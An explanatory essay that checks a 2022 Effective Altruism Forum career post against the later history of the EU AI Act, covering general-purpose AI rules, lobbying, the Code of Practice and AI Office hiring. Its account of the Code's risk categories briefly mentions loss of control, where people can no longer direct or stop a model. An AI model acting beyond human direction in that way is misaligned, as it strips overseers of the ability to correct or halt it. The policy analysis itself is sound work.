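# "Should You Work in the European Union to Do AGI Governance?": a 2022 career argument checked against the EU AI Act

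## What the 2022 post argued

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets rules for companies that sell or use AI in the EU. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. While lawmakers were still negotiating the text, some people worried about the longer-term prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, began to ask whether the EU was a good place to spend a career. Many of them belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most.

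In early 2022, the user hanadulset published *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post collects six main arguments in favour and six against, along with some shorter ones about careers on either side. It was meant for people choosing a job, a research topic or a grant, and the author notes that the arguments had already affected such choices. In the post, "AGI governance" means everything people do to steer the arrival of AGI other than the technical work of building safe systems.

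The author, hanadulset, leaned towards thinking the EU relevant, but did not weigh the arguments against one another or tell anyone what to do. The author disagreed with one argument in favour and two against, without saying which. In a later comment, the author more bluntly called the lack of EA time and money in the EU an "unfortunate mistake".

Forum users had already discussed the question. Michael Aird's *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* (2022), which the post partly prompted, lists two pieces from 2019, one on how Europe might matter for AI governance and one on EU policy careers. A pseudonymous career guide followed in 2020. In 2021 the user MathiasKB wrote an explainer, *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?*, because most early attention had gone to the proposal's broad definition of AI and its ban on "manipulative AI". Several more posts appeared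 in January 2022, and hanadulset drew on them.

### The AI Act in January 2022

The EU had 27 member states, around 450 million people and about 16% of world output at purchasing power, roughly the same share as the United States or China. Three institutions make most of its laws. The Commission, which according to the Council of the EU represents the Union's overall interests, proposes laws and later carries them out. The Council represents the national governments, and the European Parliament represents citizens. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, both examine a proposal and may amend it, and it becomes law only once they accept the same text. To agree on a text, they usually hold closed negotiations with the Commission, called trilogues. Any deal then needs formal approval.

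In January 2022 the Council was still working out its position. Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency, had circulated a partial compromise on 29 November 2021. That draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), introduced the term "general purpose AI systems", which hanadulset cited as one reason to get involved.

The drafters wanted to use the term to create an exemption. The Commission's proposal tied most duties to a system's purpose. Software that manages workers or assesses creditworthiness, for example, could count as "high-risk" and carry obligations. A system that can recognise speech, answer questions and translate has no single purpose, so the new Article 52a provided that putting such a system on the market should not in itself trigger any requirement. Duties would instead fall on whoever put it to a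 regulated use. The policy group Open Future filed the draft under the title *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (GPAI is general-purpose AI). The exemption still stood when hanadulset wrote the post, but lawmakers later reversed it.

### Why the EU might matter

Much of the favourable case rests on the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The spread is de facto when companies apply EU rules in other markets without being legally required to, and de jure when foreign governments copy the rules into their own law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). If the effect holds for AI, decisions made in Brussels also affect developers in California, so the people who shape those decisions matter more.

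In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

- The jurisdiction has a large consumer market that companies cannot afford to skip.
- It has the regulatory capacity to turn market size into enforceable rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The targets are inelastic, meaning that they cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
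- Production is non-divisible: companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to keep separate versions.

In the post, hanadulset attributes the Brussels Effect to the EU's deliberate use of legal and administrative tools. Bradford argues that it was long a largely unintended by-product of building the single market, and that market forces alone are enough to produce it. If Bradford is right, officials cannot create a Brussels Effect for AGI just by deciding to, because the five conditions would need to hold.

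The post's preliminary answer was that the EU's AI rules would have influence abroad, and it pointed to a forthcoming paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), published that August, tentatively concluded that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the AI Act, especially for high-risk products from large US technology companies. The high-risk category covered an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. It did not include foundation models, the general pre-trained systems on which other products run, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought the developers of these models might want anything built on them to meet EU requirements by default.

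In *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, MathiasKB (2022) was more doubtful about AGI in particular. If private companies improve AI step by step, all five conditions hold. If governments and a few firms race for a prize that goes mostly to the winner, three of them fail. Winning is then worth more than access to the European market. Member states block rules that cut across their national interests, and the EU has no diplomatic tools strong enough to change a race between outsiders. Developers slowed by the rules either move or lose to those who do. This is awkward for the argument because many people worried about AGI fear such a race most.

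The post also argued that now was a good time to get involved, because EU institutions were still writing the AI Act and would have to give legal meaning to words like "accuracy", "robustness" and "general purpose". EU laws stay in force for a long time and later laws build on them, so hanadulset suggested that these definitions could shape industry practice for decades, and that there might not be another chance to influence them before AGI.

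Besides rules, the EU can spread technical standards, trade clauses and ethics reviews for research through international bodies. The EU or its members led or co-led the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, the OECD's AI observatory and the Global Partnership on AI, and the EU's relations with China were better than America's. The argument is meant to hold whether or not the EU's approach is good, since there is reason to help spread a good approach and to correct or contain a bad one. *European Union AI Development and Governance Partnerships*, a 2022 post by the forum account EU AI Governance, makes the same point about an EU approach weakened by industry lobbying.

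The post also argues that Europe is more inclined towards safety than the US or China. It claims that European consumers demand more trustworthy goods. It also cites the precautionary principle in the EU's treaties, which favours acting against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. Finally, it argues that the EU, being behind in AI, has an incentive to slow the leaders with trade barriers such as requirements for trustworthy AI. Bradford supports the claim about precaution but is sceptical of protectionist motives, at least in competition cases, where the winners have mostly been other American companies. The incentive to hold back rivals is also a weak guarantee of safety, since it would disappear if Europe caught up.

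Another argument for policy work is that people who join a leading AI lab may have less influence from within than they had hoped. hanadulset noted that DeepMind had failed in its bid for more independence from Google, and that key safety staff had left OpenAI after its deal with Microsoft. The post also cited an outside survey that had found dozens of AGI projects where EAs had no direct contacts, and secrecy could hide others. Limited influence inside labs would leave more for public policy to do. This is a reason to work on policy anywhere, though, and the EU is only one of several places to do it.

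The last main argument is that political capital (credibility, contacts and expertise) takes years to build, and every AI file is an opportunity to gain some. The influential people in AI policy in 2022 had often worked on earlier privacy or cybersecurity files. By the same logic, those who worked on the AI Act would be advising governments when AGI came near. If people concerned about AGI stayed away, people who did not share their concern would fill those roles. One commenter added that a reputation for AI expertise carries over to other technology files. The author agreed, but warned that regional knowledge and contacts do not transfer to Washington or Beijing.

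### Why it might not

The plainest objection is that the EU builds little of the technology. Only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, and they were far from the best funded. If the influence of EU policy depends on the EU's share of the field, it will fall as that share falls. The forum account EU AI Governance (2022) collected the figures of the time in *Argument Against Impact*. Of 30 of the world's best-funded AI start-ups, 16 were American, nine Chinese, three British, one Canadian, one Singaporean and none from the EU. Nearly 60% of top-tier researchers worked for American universities and companies. Europe, including Britain, published 27% of AI papers, close to China's 28% and well above the American 19%, so it was weaker in money and companies than in research output.

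A broader objection is that EU legislation will not change the outcome enough to justify the effort. This objection is strongest if AGI is less than about five years away, because the law will not have had time to reshape industry, or more than 40 years away, because later changes will have erased the law's effects. *Will the EU regulations on AI matter to the rest of the world?* (2022), a companion post by the same author, describes three ways in which the rules could fail. They could be so burdensome that companies leave the market, they could fail to spread abroad, or they could be easy to satisfy and change nothing. The author considered the last of these by far the most likely bad outcome. In the post's example, modelled on cookie banners, a developer ticks a box to confirm that an algorithm is aligned with humanity's values, everyone feels good, and the momentum for something better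 is lost.

Strict EU rules might also do harm by slowing American AI research more than Chinese research, since American AI companies earn more in Europe. If alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, turns out to be easy, the main question is who builds AGI first, and the rules would have helped China. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would be less likely to use AGI in ways that EAs would endorse. The obvious remedy is to control the supply of inputs. The EU has one strong source of leverage there, the Dutch firm ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, but hanadulset doubted that a divided EU committed to open trade would ever use it.

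If AGI comes out of a military or intelligence project, the EU would play little part. It has no equivalent of the Pentagon, the National Security Agency or the US defence research agency DARPA, and even optimists did not expect a meaningful EU military system within ten years. The Council of the EU's draft of the AI Act also explicitly excluded national security and purely military AI. The 2020 career guide *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* had already predicted that NATO would matter more than the EU for a common position on military AI.

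The EU could also weaken or break up. Brexit showed that members can leave, and disputes over migration, foreign policy and the rule of law were unresolved. Past crises had mostly moved more power to Brussels, but hanadulset attributed that partly to leaders who happened to respond well. If the EU collapsed, its laws would remain in national statute books, but people who had built careers in its institutions would lose their influence.

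The final objection is that policy work anywhere may backfire. Explaining AGI to politicians to justify safety rules could persuade them to race for it. Once safety becomes a political topic, interested parties have reason to fund research that sways the debate instead of solving the problem, as happened with tobacco and climate change. The effort may also be wasted, because nobody could prove that any given EA recommendation would improve on what the EU would have done anyway.

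### The career arguments

The shorter arguments are about individuals. EU citizens cannot easily become American, British or Chinese, so Brussels may be where they fit best. EU jobs pay well, are hard to get and build a useful network. They also cover many subjects, so somebody who loses faith in AI policy can move to development aid, health or animal welfare. The post based this claim of flexibility on the experience of three EAs in EU institutions.

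hanadulset counted about five full-time-equivalent EAs working on EU AI governance, a number that supports arguments both for and against joining them. The next person is unusually valuable in so small a field, but there are few stable jobs and no established network like those around GovAI in Britain or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Funders could hesitate because there were too few people to use the money well, and the lack of money could in turn deter people from joining. In the comments, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, advertised for an EU policy analyst.

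### What the commenters changed

The post was first titled "Is the European Union relevant for AGI governance?" A commenter objected that this conflated whether EU policy affects the course of AI with whether a person should pursue work in EU policymaking. An argument for the EU's relevance is also an argument for working there, but the reverse does not hold. For example, being able to switch to animal welfare is a good reason to become an EU official, but it is not evidence that the EU will influence AGI.

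Sorted this way, several arguments in favour are only about careers, and the one about slowing American research becomes an argument in favour, because an institution that can shift the balance between the US and China is clearly relevant and someone inside it might prevent the damage. hanadulset first resisted the distinction, then accepted it and changed the title and introduction but not the arguments.

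Another commenter thought the list missed what would matter most in a crisis. The commenter argued that the EU matters most when states cooperate through institutions, but that catastrophic AGI development would probably look more like a contest of power and would require fast, decisive action. The commenter could just about imagine the US government acting that way, but could hardly imagine it of the EU. In response, the author drafted a seventh argument against, citing member states' vetoes, an EU budget of about 1.5% of GDP compared with roughly 20% for the US federal government, and the lack of an EU equivalent to the American executive order.

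hanadulset replied that speed matters most if governments must act within three to six months. Over longer periods, hanadulset argued, the EU has the advantage, because it had kept passing technology laws while the US Congress had been deadlocked for years. hanadulset hoped that by the time of an emergency, a standing agency would already have a mandate to probe and audit AI code and more than 20 years of practice, which would only be possible if AGI were a long way off.

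### Expectations that can be checked

Four of the post's expectations are definite enough to compare with later events:

- Negotiations on the AI Act would probably last until 2023.
- The Act's legal concepts could shape how industry handles accuracy and robustness for the next 15 to 30 years.
- The EU, because it lags in AI, would have an incentive to slow the leaders with demanding rules.
- If AGI arrives within about five years, which from early 2022 means by early 2027, the legislation will come too late to have much effect on industry and research.

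## How general-purpose AI entered the law, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal based duties on how a system is used, so a model with hundreds of uses had no clear place in it. Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that people saw this gap well before ChatGPT. Risto Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which lobbied for rules on such models, so this is a participant's account, but documents from the time support its main point.

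The Commission held a public consultation in the summer of 2021. One reply, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), came from researchers mostly at two Cambridge centres. They pointed out that a second company could fine-tune a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (train it further for a particular task) to make legal or medical decisions, and that the proposal left unclear which of the two companies had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to deal with this before general-purpose systems dominated the market. They also wanted the law to cover harm to society as a whole, and suggested that a public register might record the computing power behind each system. Both ideas reappeared later in another form, though there is no evidence that this reply was the reason.

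The Future of Life Institute (FLI) submitted its own paper in August 2021. Uuk recalls that the paper warned about general-purpose AI, although the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) listed a ban on manipulative AI first among its recommendations. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also dates the first calls to regulate general-purpose AI to that month.

The Slovenian draft of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose AI only to exempt it. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) explains that the maker of a general system may have little or no influence over whether someone else's product complies. Uuk describes the draft as an early hint that these systems needed their own treatment, but that reading is generous because the draft freed their makers from any duties.

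### The French draft and the Council's position

The exemption lasted less than six months. France took over the Council presidency in January 2022, and in May it circulated the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), which replaced the exemption with three new articles. Where the requirements for high-risk AI referred to a system's "intended purpose", these articles substituted its possible use. If customers might use a system for something high-risk, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) would have to manage risks, document the system, and meet requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider would also have to help companies that built on the system.

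Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. A larger provider was also exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed going further by requiring providers to assess foreseeable misuse, enter their systems in an EU database, and have an independent body check them before sale. Much of its argument concerned small European firms, which would have to make large, mainly American systems comply if the law exempted the developers. This might be technically impossible. The institute took this point from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. The paper does not mention AGI.

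Others also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, for their own reasons. In November 2022, Mozilla (2022) made the same complaint about the burden on small firms. ALLAI (2023) told its readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI, which it said did not exist. Because the demand extended well beyond people worried about AGI, it is hard to credit them with the result.

The Czech presidency, which followed the French, proposed that general-purpose systems with high-risk uses should meet all the high-risk requirements, but left the Commission to adapt those requirements later through implementing acts. The Council adopted this position unanimously on 6 December 2022. According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September. So the national governments had already agreed to regulate these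 systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, but had put off deciding how.

### ChatGPT and the Parliament

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). This fits the earlier record if they were surprised by how quickly the issue became urgent.

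The Parliament had not yet settled its position. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member who had earlier suggested a version of FLI's request to cover general-purpose systems by default, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts 67 meetings on AI between members of the Parliament and outside parties that month, the most of any month that year.

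The Parliament then dropped the blanket classification and wrote separate duties for "foundation models" themselves. Under its Article 28b, developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, however their customers used the model. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that the output was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, likened the effort to regulate general-purpose AI through the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

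### The revolt of November 2023

By late October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were close to agreeing on a tiered system in which all foundation models would carry some duties and the most powerful ones, most of them from outside Europe, would carry more. The Spanish presidency presented a text on 5 November. Four days later, at a Council working group meeting, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for a code of conduct instead. Taylor Wessing writes that the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

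Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued that the rules would stop them from catching up with American and Chinese rivals. Opponents of the tiers also objected on principle that the Act was supposed to regulate uses of AI, and that rules for models departed from this approach.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) replied that developers sell models as products, and that the companies building on them cannot repair flaws that come from the original data and design. It also argued that companies can walk away from a voluntary code, as X had done with the EU's code on disinformation. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) had already addressed the economic worry, arguing that money, computing power and talent, rather than regulation, would decide whether Europe caught up. The point about voluntary codes seems hard to rebut, but the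 economic one is less certain, since compliance costs that are negligible for Google are a burden for a company with 20 employees.

*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* claims that a lagging EU would want to slow the leaders down. The tiers were a nearly ideal test of this claim because they would have applied mainly to foreign companies, yet the EU's three largest economies opposed them.

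France wrote the first duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed. Cédric O, then the French minister for digital affairs, said that year that he wanted more regulation, even if it meant a different framework from America's. By 2023 he was advising Mistral and held shares in it, and he wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. A country that is behind in AI has a reason to burden the leading companies only until it has a competitor of its own to protect.

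The claim was still partly right. In 2022, FLI had appealed to the same incentive by stressing that the developers were American or Chinese, while the firms left with the burden were European. The Parliament, which answers to voters across the Union rather than to national industry ministries, kept insisting on binding rules.

### The deal

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and initially identified the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them. It mentioned no penalties. At the end of the month France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. The last round of talks took 36 hours and ended in a deal on 8 December 2023. The Parliament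 approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

The post seems to have been right that decisions were being made in early 2022. Within months of its publication, the Council had turned an exemption into a set of duties. The post also correctly expected the negotiations to last until 2023.

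The post's expectation that early legal definitions would last was less accurate. In the French draft, "general purpose" meant a system "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". In the final law, it means a model that "displays significant generality". The rules that matter most for AGI took shape only in the last months of 2023, so anyone who had won an argument over wording in 2022 had to win it again. Early work may still have brought contacts and credibility, which the post also stressed.

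### What the law requires

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

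Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The providers of such models have further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model.
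- They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

To show that they comply with either set of duties, providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice.

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). During the negotiations, the Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria later, while the Parliament wanted them in the Act. The final Act sets a threshold but requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

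A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and four more to work out how to adjust the model, which gives the factor of six.

Training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. With that much data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

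The smaller model could still fall under the presumption. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Another 3.7 × 10^24 operations of that kind would bring the model up to the threshold.

Computation is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better methods get more capability from the same amount. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

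### What the law leaves out

Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. The exclusion goes back to the drafts of 2021. The Slovenian presidency left out national security on the grounds that the EU treaties reserve it to each member state.

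The Act therefore wrote into law the post's point that the EU is irrelevant to military projects. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption somewhat, so a company that sells a model both to the public and to an army still has duties for the civilian product. But a government laboratory that builds AGI for defence and never markets it has no duties under the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

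### Who moved the text

Most of the detailed accounts of the lobbying come from participants or campaigners. Uuk worked on the provisions for FLI, and hanadulset's post thanks Uuk for feedback. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns for tighter limits on lobbying. The facts in these accounts are useful, but each source has a reason to tell the story in a certain way.

FLI's requests of 2022 and 2023 can at least be set beside the final law.

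| What FLI asked for | What the law contains |
|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | Yes, through duties on the model's provider |
| No escape by disclaiming high-risk uses | Yes, the duties apply whatever the use |
| Attention to harm to society as a whole | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| The same duties for all general-purpose AI | No, there are two tiers |
| Independent assessment before release | No, Article 55 requires evaluation but no outside assessor |
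| Checks on customers and how they use the model | No |
| An independent EU body for AI | In part, as an AI Office inside the Commission |

FLI got much of the structure it wanted but few of the external checks. It is unclear whether its requests were the reason, since Mozilla, ALLAI and associations of small businesses pressed for some of the same things, and 18 governments sent the Slovenian presidency written comments on the proposal. *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, lists the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements but gives no evidence. ControlAI's campaign began in November 2023, five months after the Parliament had voted for binding rules by a huge majority. The Parliament's refusal to give way explains the outcome well enough without the campaign.

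Industry had far more access to senior Commission officials than civil society or researchers did. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), 78% of these officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. An earlier report by the group counted 97 such meetings, of which 84 (87%) were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. The group does not explain the difference between the two percentages.

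However, meetings show that industry had access, which does not prove that it had influence. Two-thirds of the meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023 were also with industry, yet the Parliament adopted the strictest rules of the three institutions.

The evidence is more direct for the two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was a former minister. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI company and dined with President Macron alongside Mistral, boasted that he would say something one week and the highest level of the state would announce it the next. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, it argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, and the German government took the same position. Germany may have reached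 that view on its own, since its economy ministry already wanted a domestic AI industry, but the timing and wording are consistent with Aleph Alpha's influence.

The large American companies tried to change the details. Meta sent governments a 134-page document proposing new wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and Google opposed the top tier altogether, comparing it to inspecting how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. Both companies wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the requirement for a training summary remained. Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts, and Article 55 does not mention them.

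Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies captured the process and that little beyond transparency rules remained for most models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". Mistral and its allies had wanted no binding rules for models at all and did not get that, though they seem to have weakened the law considerably. The top tier was also narrow at first. By Corporate Europe Observatory's account, only GPT-4 was above the threshold in March 2024, whereas an estimate from the previous autumn had put about ten providers in the strictest category then under discussion.

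The post warned that policy work would politicise safety, and this partly happened. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes the focus on existential risk as useful to big technology companies, because it got them meetings with politicians and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The charge is awkward for FLI, which wanted binding rules as much as its critics did.

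There is less sign of the distorted research that hanadulset feared. The companies mostly argued about costs, competitiveness and who should carry the duties, and seldom about whether advanced AI was dangerous. FLI wrote about bias and small businesses in its 2022 paper, then warned in its July 2023 paper of chemical and biological weapons and of AI that surpasses human intelligence. But ChatGPT probably did more to cause the fierce lobbying than anything safety groups wrote, because it had made these models worth fighting over.

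## The AI Office and the jobs the law created, 2024 to 2026

When hanadulset counted about five full-time-equivalent EAs working on EU AI governance, nobody in the EU had the job of supervising AI models. The AI Act created that job and gave it to the AI Office, a new part of the Commission. Euronews (2024) reported on 29 May that Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, would lead a staff of 140, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit.

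The Office develops tests of what general-purpose models can do, decides which models carry systemic risk, and investigates companies that may have broken the rules, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. It also promotes the use of AI, especially by small firms. Of its six units, AI Safety handles systemic risk, and Regulation and Compliance handles much of the rest of the Act. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, health and "AI for societal good", which means many of the Office's jobs have little to do with AI risk.

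### Writing the Code of Practice

The Office's first large task was to organise the voluntary Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. The Commission had chosen 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, and IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces their biographies. Four led the group on transparency and copyright, and the other nine led the three groups that wrote the safety and security chapter.

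The Code of Practice took four drafts and more than ten workshops with developers (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). The AI Office missed its 2 May 2025 deadline (Euronews, 2025), and the Commission published the Code on 10 July.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must first write a framework that states how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has already built. The company then goes through the same steps for each model:

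1. It identifies the risks.
2. It analyses them, using tests, written scenarios of how harm could come about, and estimates of probability and severity.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by the standards it set in advance.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Every signatory has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a model. Loss of control is close to what worried hanadulset's readers, and the 2021 and 2022 drafts had nothing like it.

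Signatories must also, as a rule, have independent outsiders test their models, which partly makes up for Article 55 not requiring an outside assessor. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days and protect their models against theft, including by their own employees. Campos points out that Anthropic removed insider threats from its security standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4.

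AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes two large gaps in the Code. Companies decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, and the Code does not cover models that a company uses only internally, for example to do AI research. The second gap matters a great deal if AGI first appears inside a laboratory. The article is otherwise favorable to the Code, as is Campos, but its author, Henry Papadatos, gave feedback during the drafting. Neither account tests whether companies became safer.

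### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that had fought binding rules for models, also signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, but says that some signatories may not appear immediately. The list does not include the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

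Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Both companies must still obey the Act. Meta must show in another way that it complies with all of its duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright.

### Where the authors came from

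Most of the nine people who led work on the safety chapter had already worked on risks from advanced AI. The clearest cases are these six:

- Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, led the group on technical safeguards.
- Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI).
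- Alexander Zacherl helped build that institute's technical team.
- Marta Ziosi researched standards for the most advanced models at Oxford.
- Markus Anderljung had been deputy director of GovAI and co-wrote the paper on the Brussels Effect that hanadulset's post was waiting for.

Matthias Samwald, a professor in Vienna, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, are harder to classify. Samwald's biography lists both medical AI and safety, and Reuel worked on technical tools for AI governance in general. Marietje Schaake came from politics and had spent ten years in the European Parliament. The four people in charge of transparency and copyright were mainly specialists in those subjects or in the social effects of AI.

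This is good evidence that people from AI-risk research shaped the rules. It is weaker evidence for moving to Brussels early, because most of the nine built their reputations in Britain or North America before the Commission invited them in. Their biographies also don't show that they belonged to effective altruism, a narrower group than people who study AI risk.

### Staff, and the trouble finding them

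The Office grew more slowly than its tasks. In December 2024, Voss complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* that only about 30 of its staff worked on the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a higher total in autumn 2025. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen gave new figures in a 2026 parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July 2026, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put the unit that would use the new powers over frontier models at 36 people.

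| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff on safety or the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | Over 140 | Over 40 in the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 in the enforcing unit | Stan |

The two figures for 2026 may differ because they were counted differently or because people left. Either figure is far below what the unit's advisers wanted. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission for 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 on the Act as a whole. They praised the existing staff but said urgent deadlines took up all their time, so it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

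Britain's AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, roughly 90 of them technical. It had started with £100 million, compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million. The comparison is slightly less favourable to Britain than it looks, because AISI does research and has no law to enforce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with excellent hiring but note that it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The AI Office has legal powers but too few people to use them.

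Pay is one reason the AI Office has had trouble hiring. Transformer found that its salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. The EU's rigid pay scales left little room to offer more, whereas AISI could exceed normal civil service pay. Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

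AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and an informal wish to balance 27 nationalities narrows the pool of candidates further. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

The Office still attracted some strong candidates. Jan Brauner, the first member of the AI Safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to Brussels.

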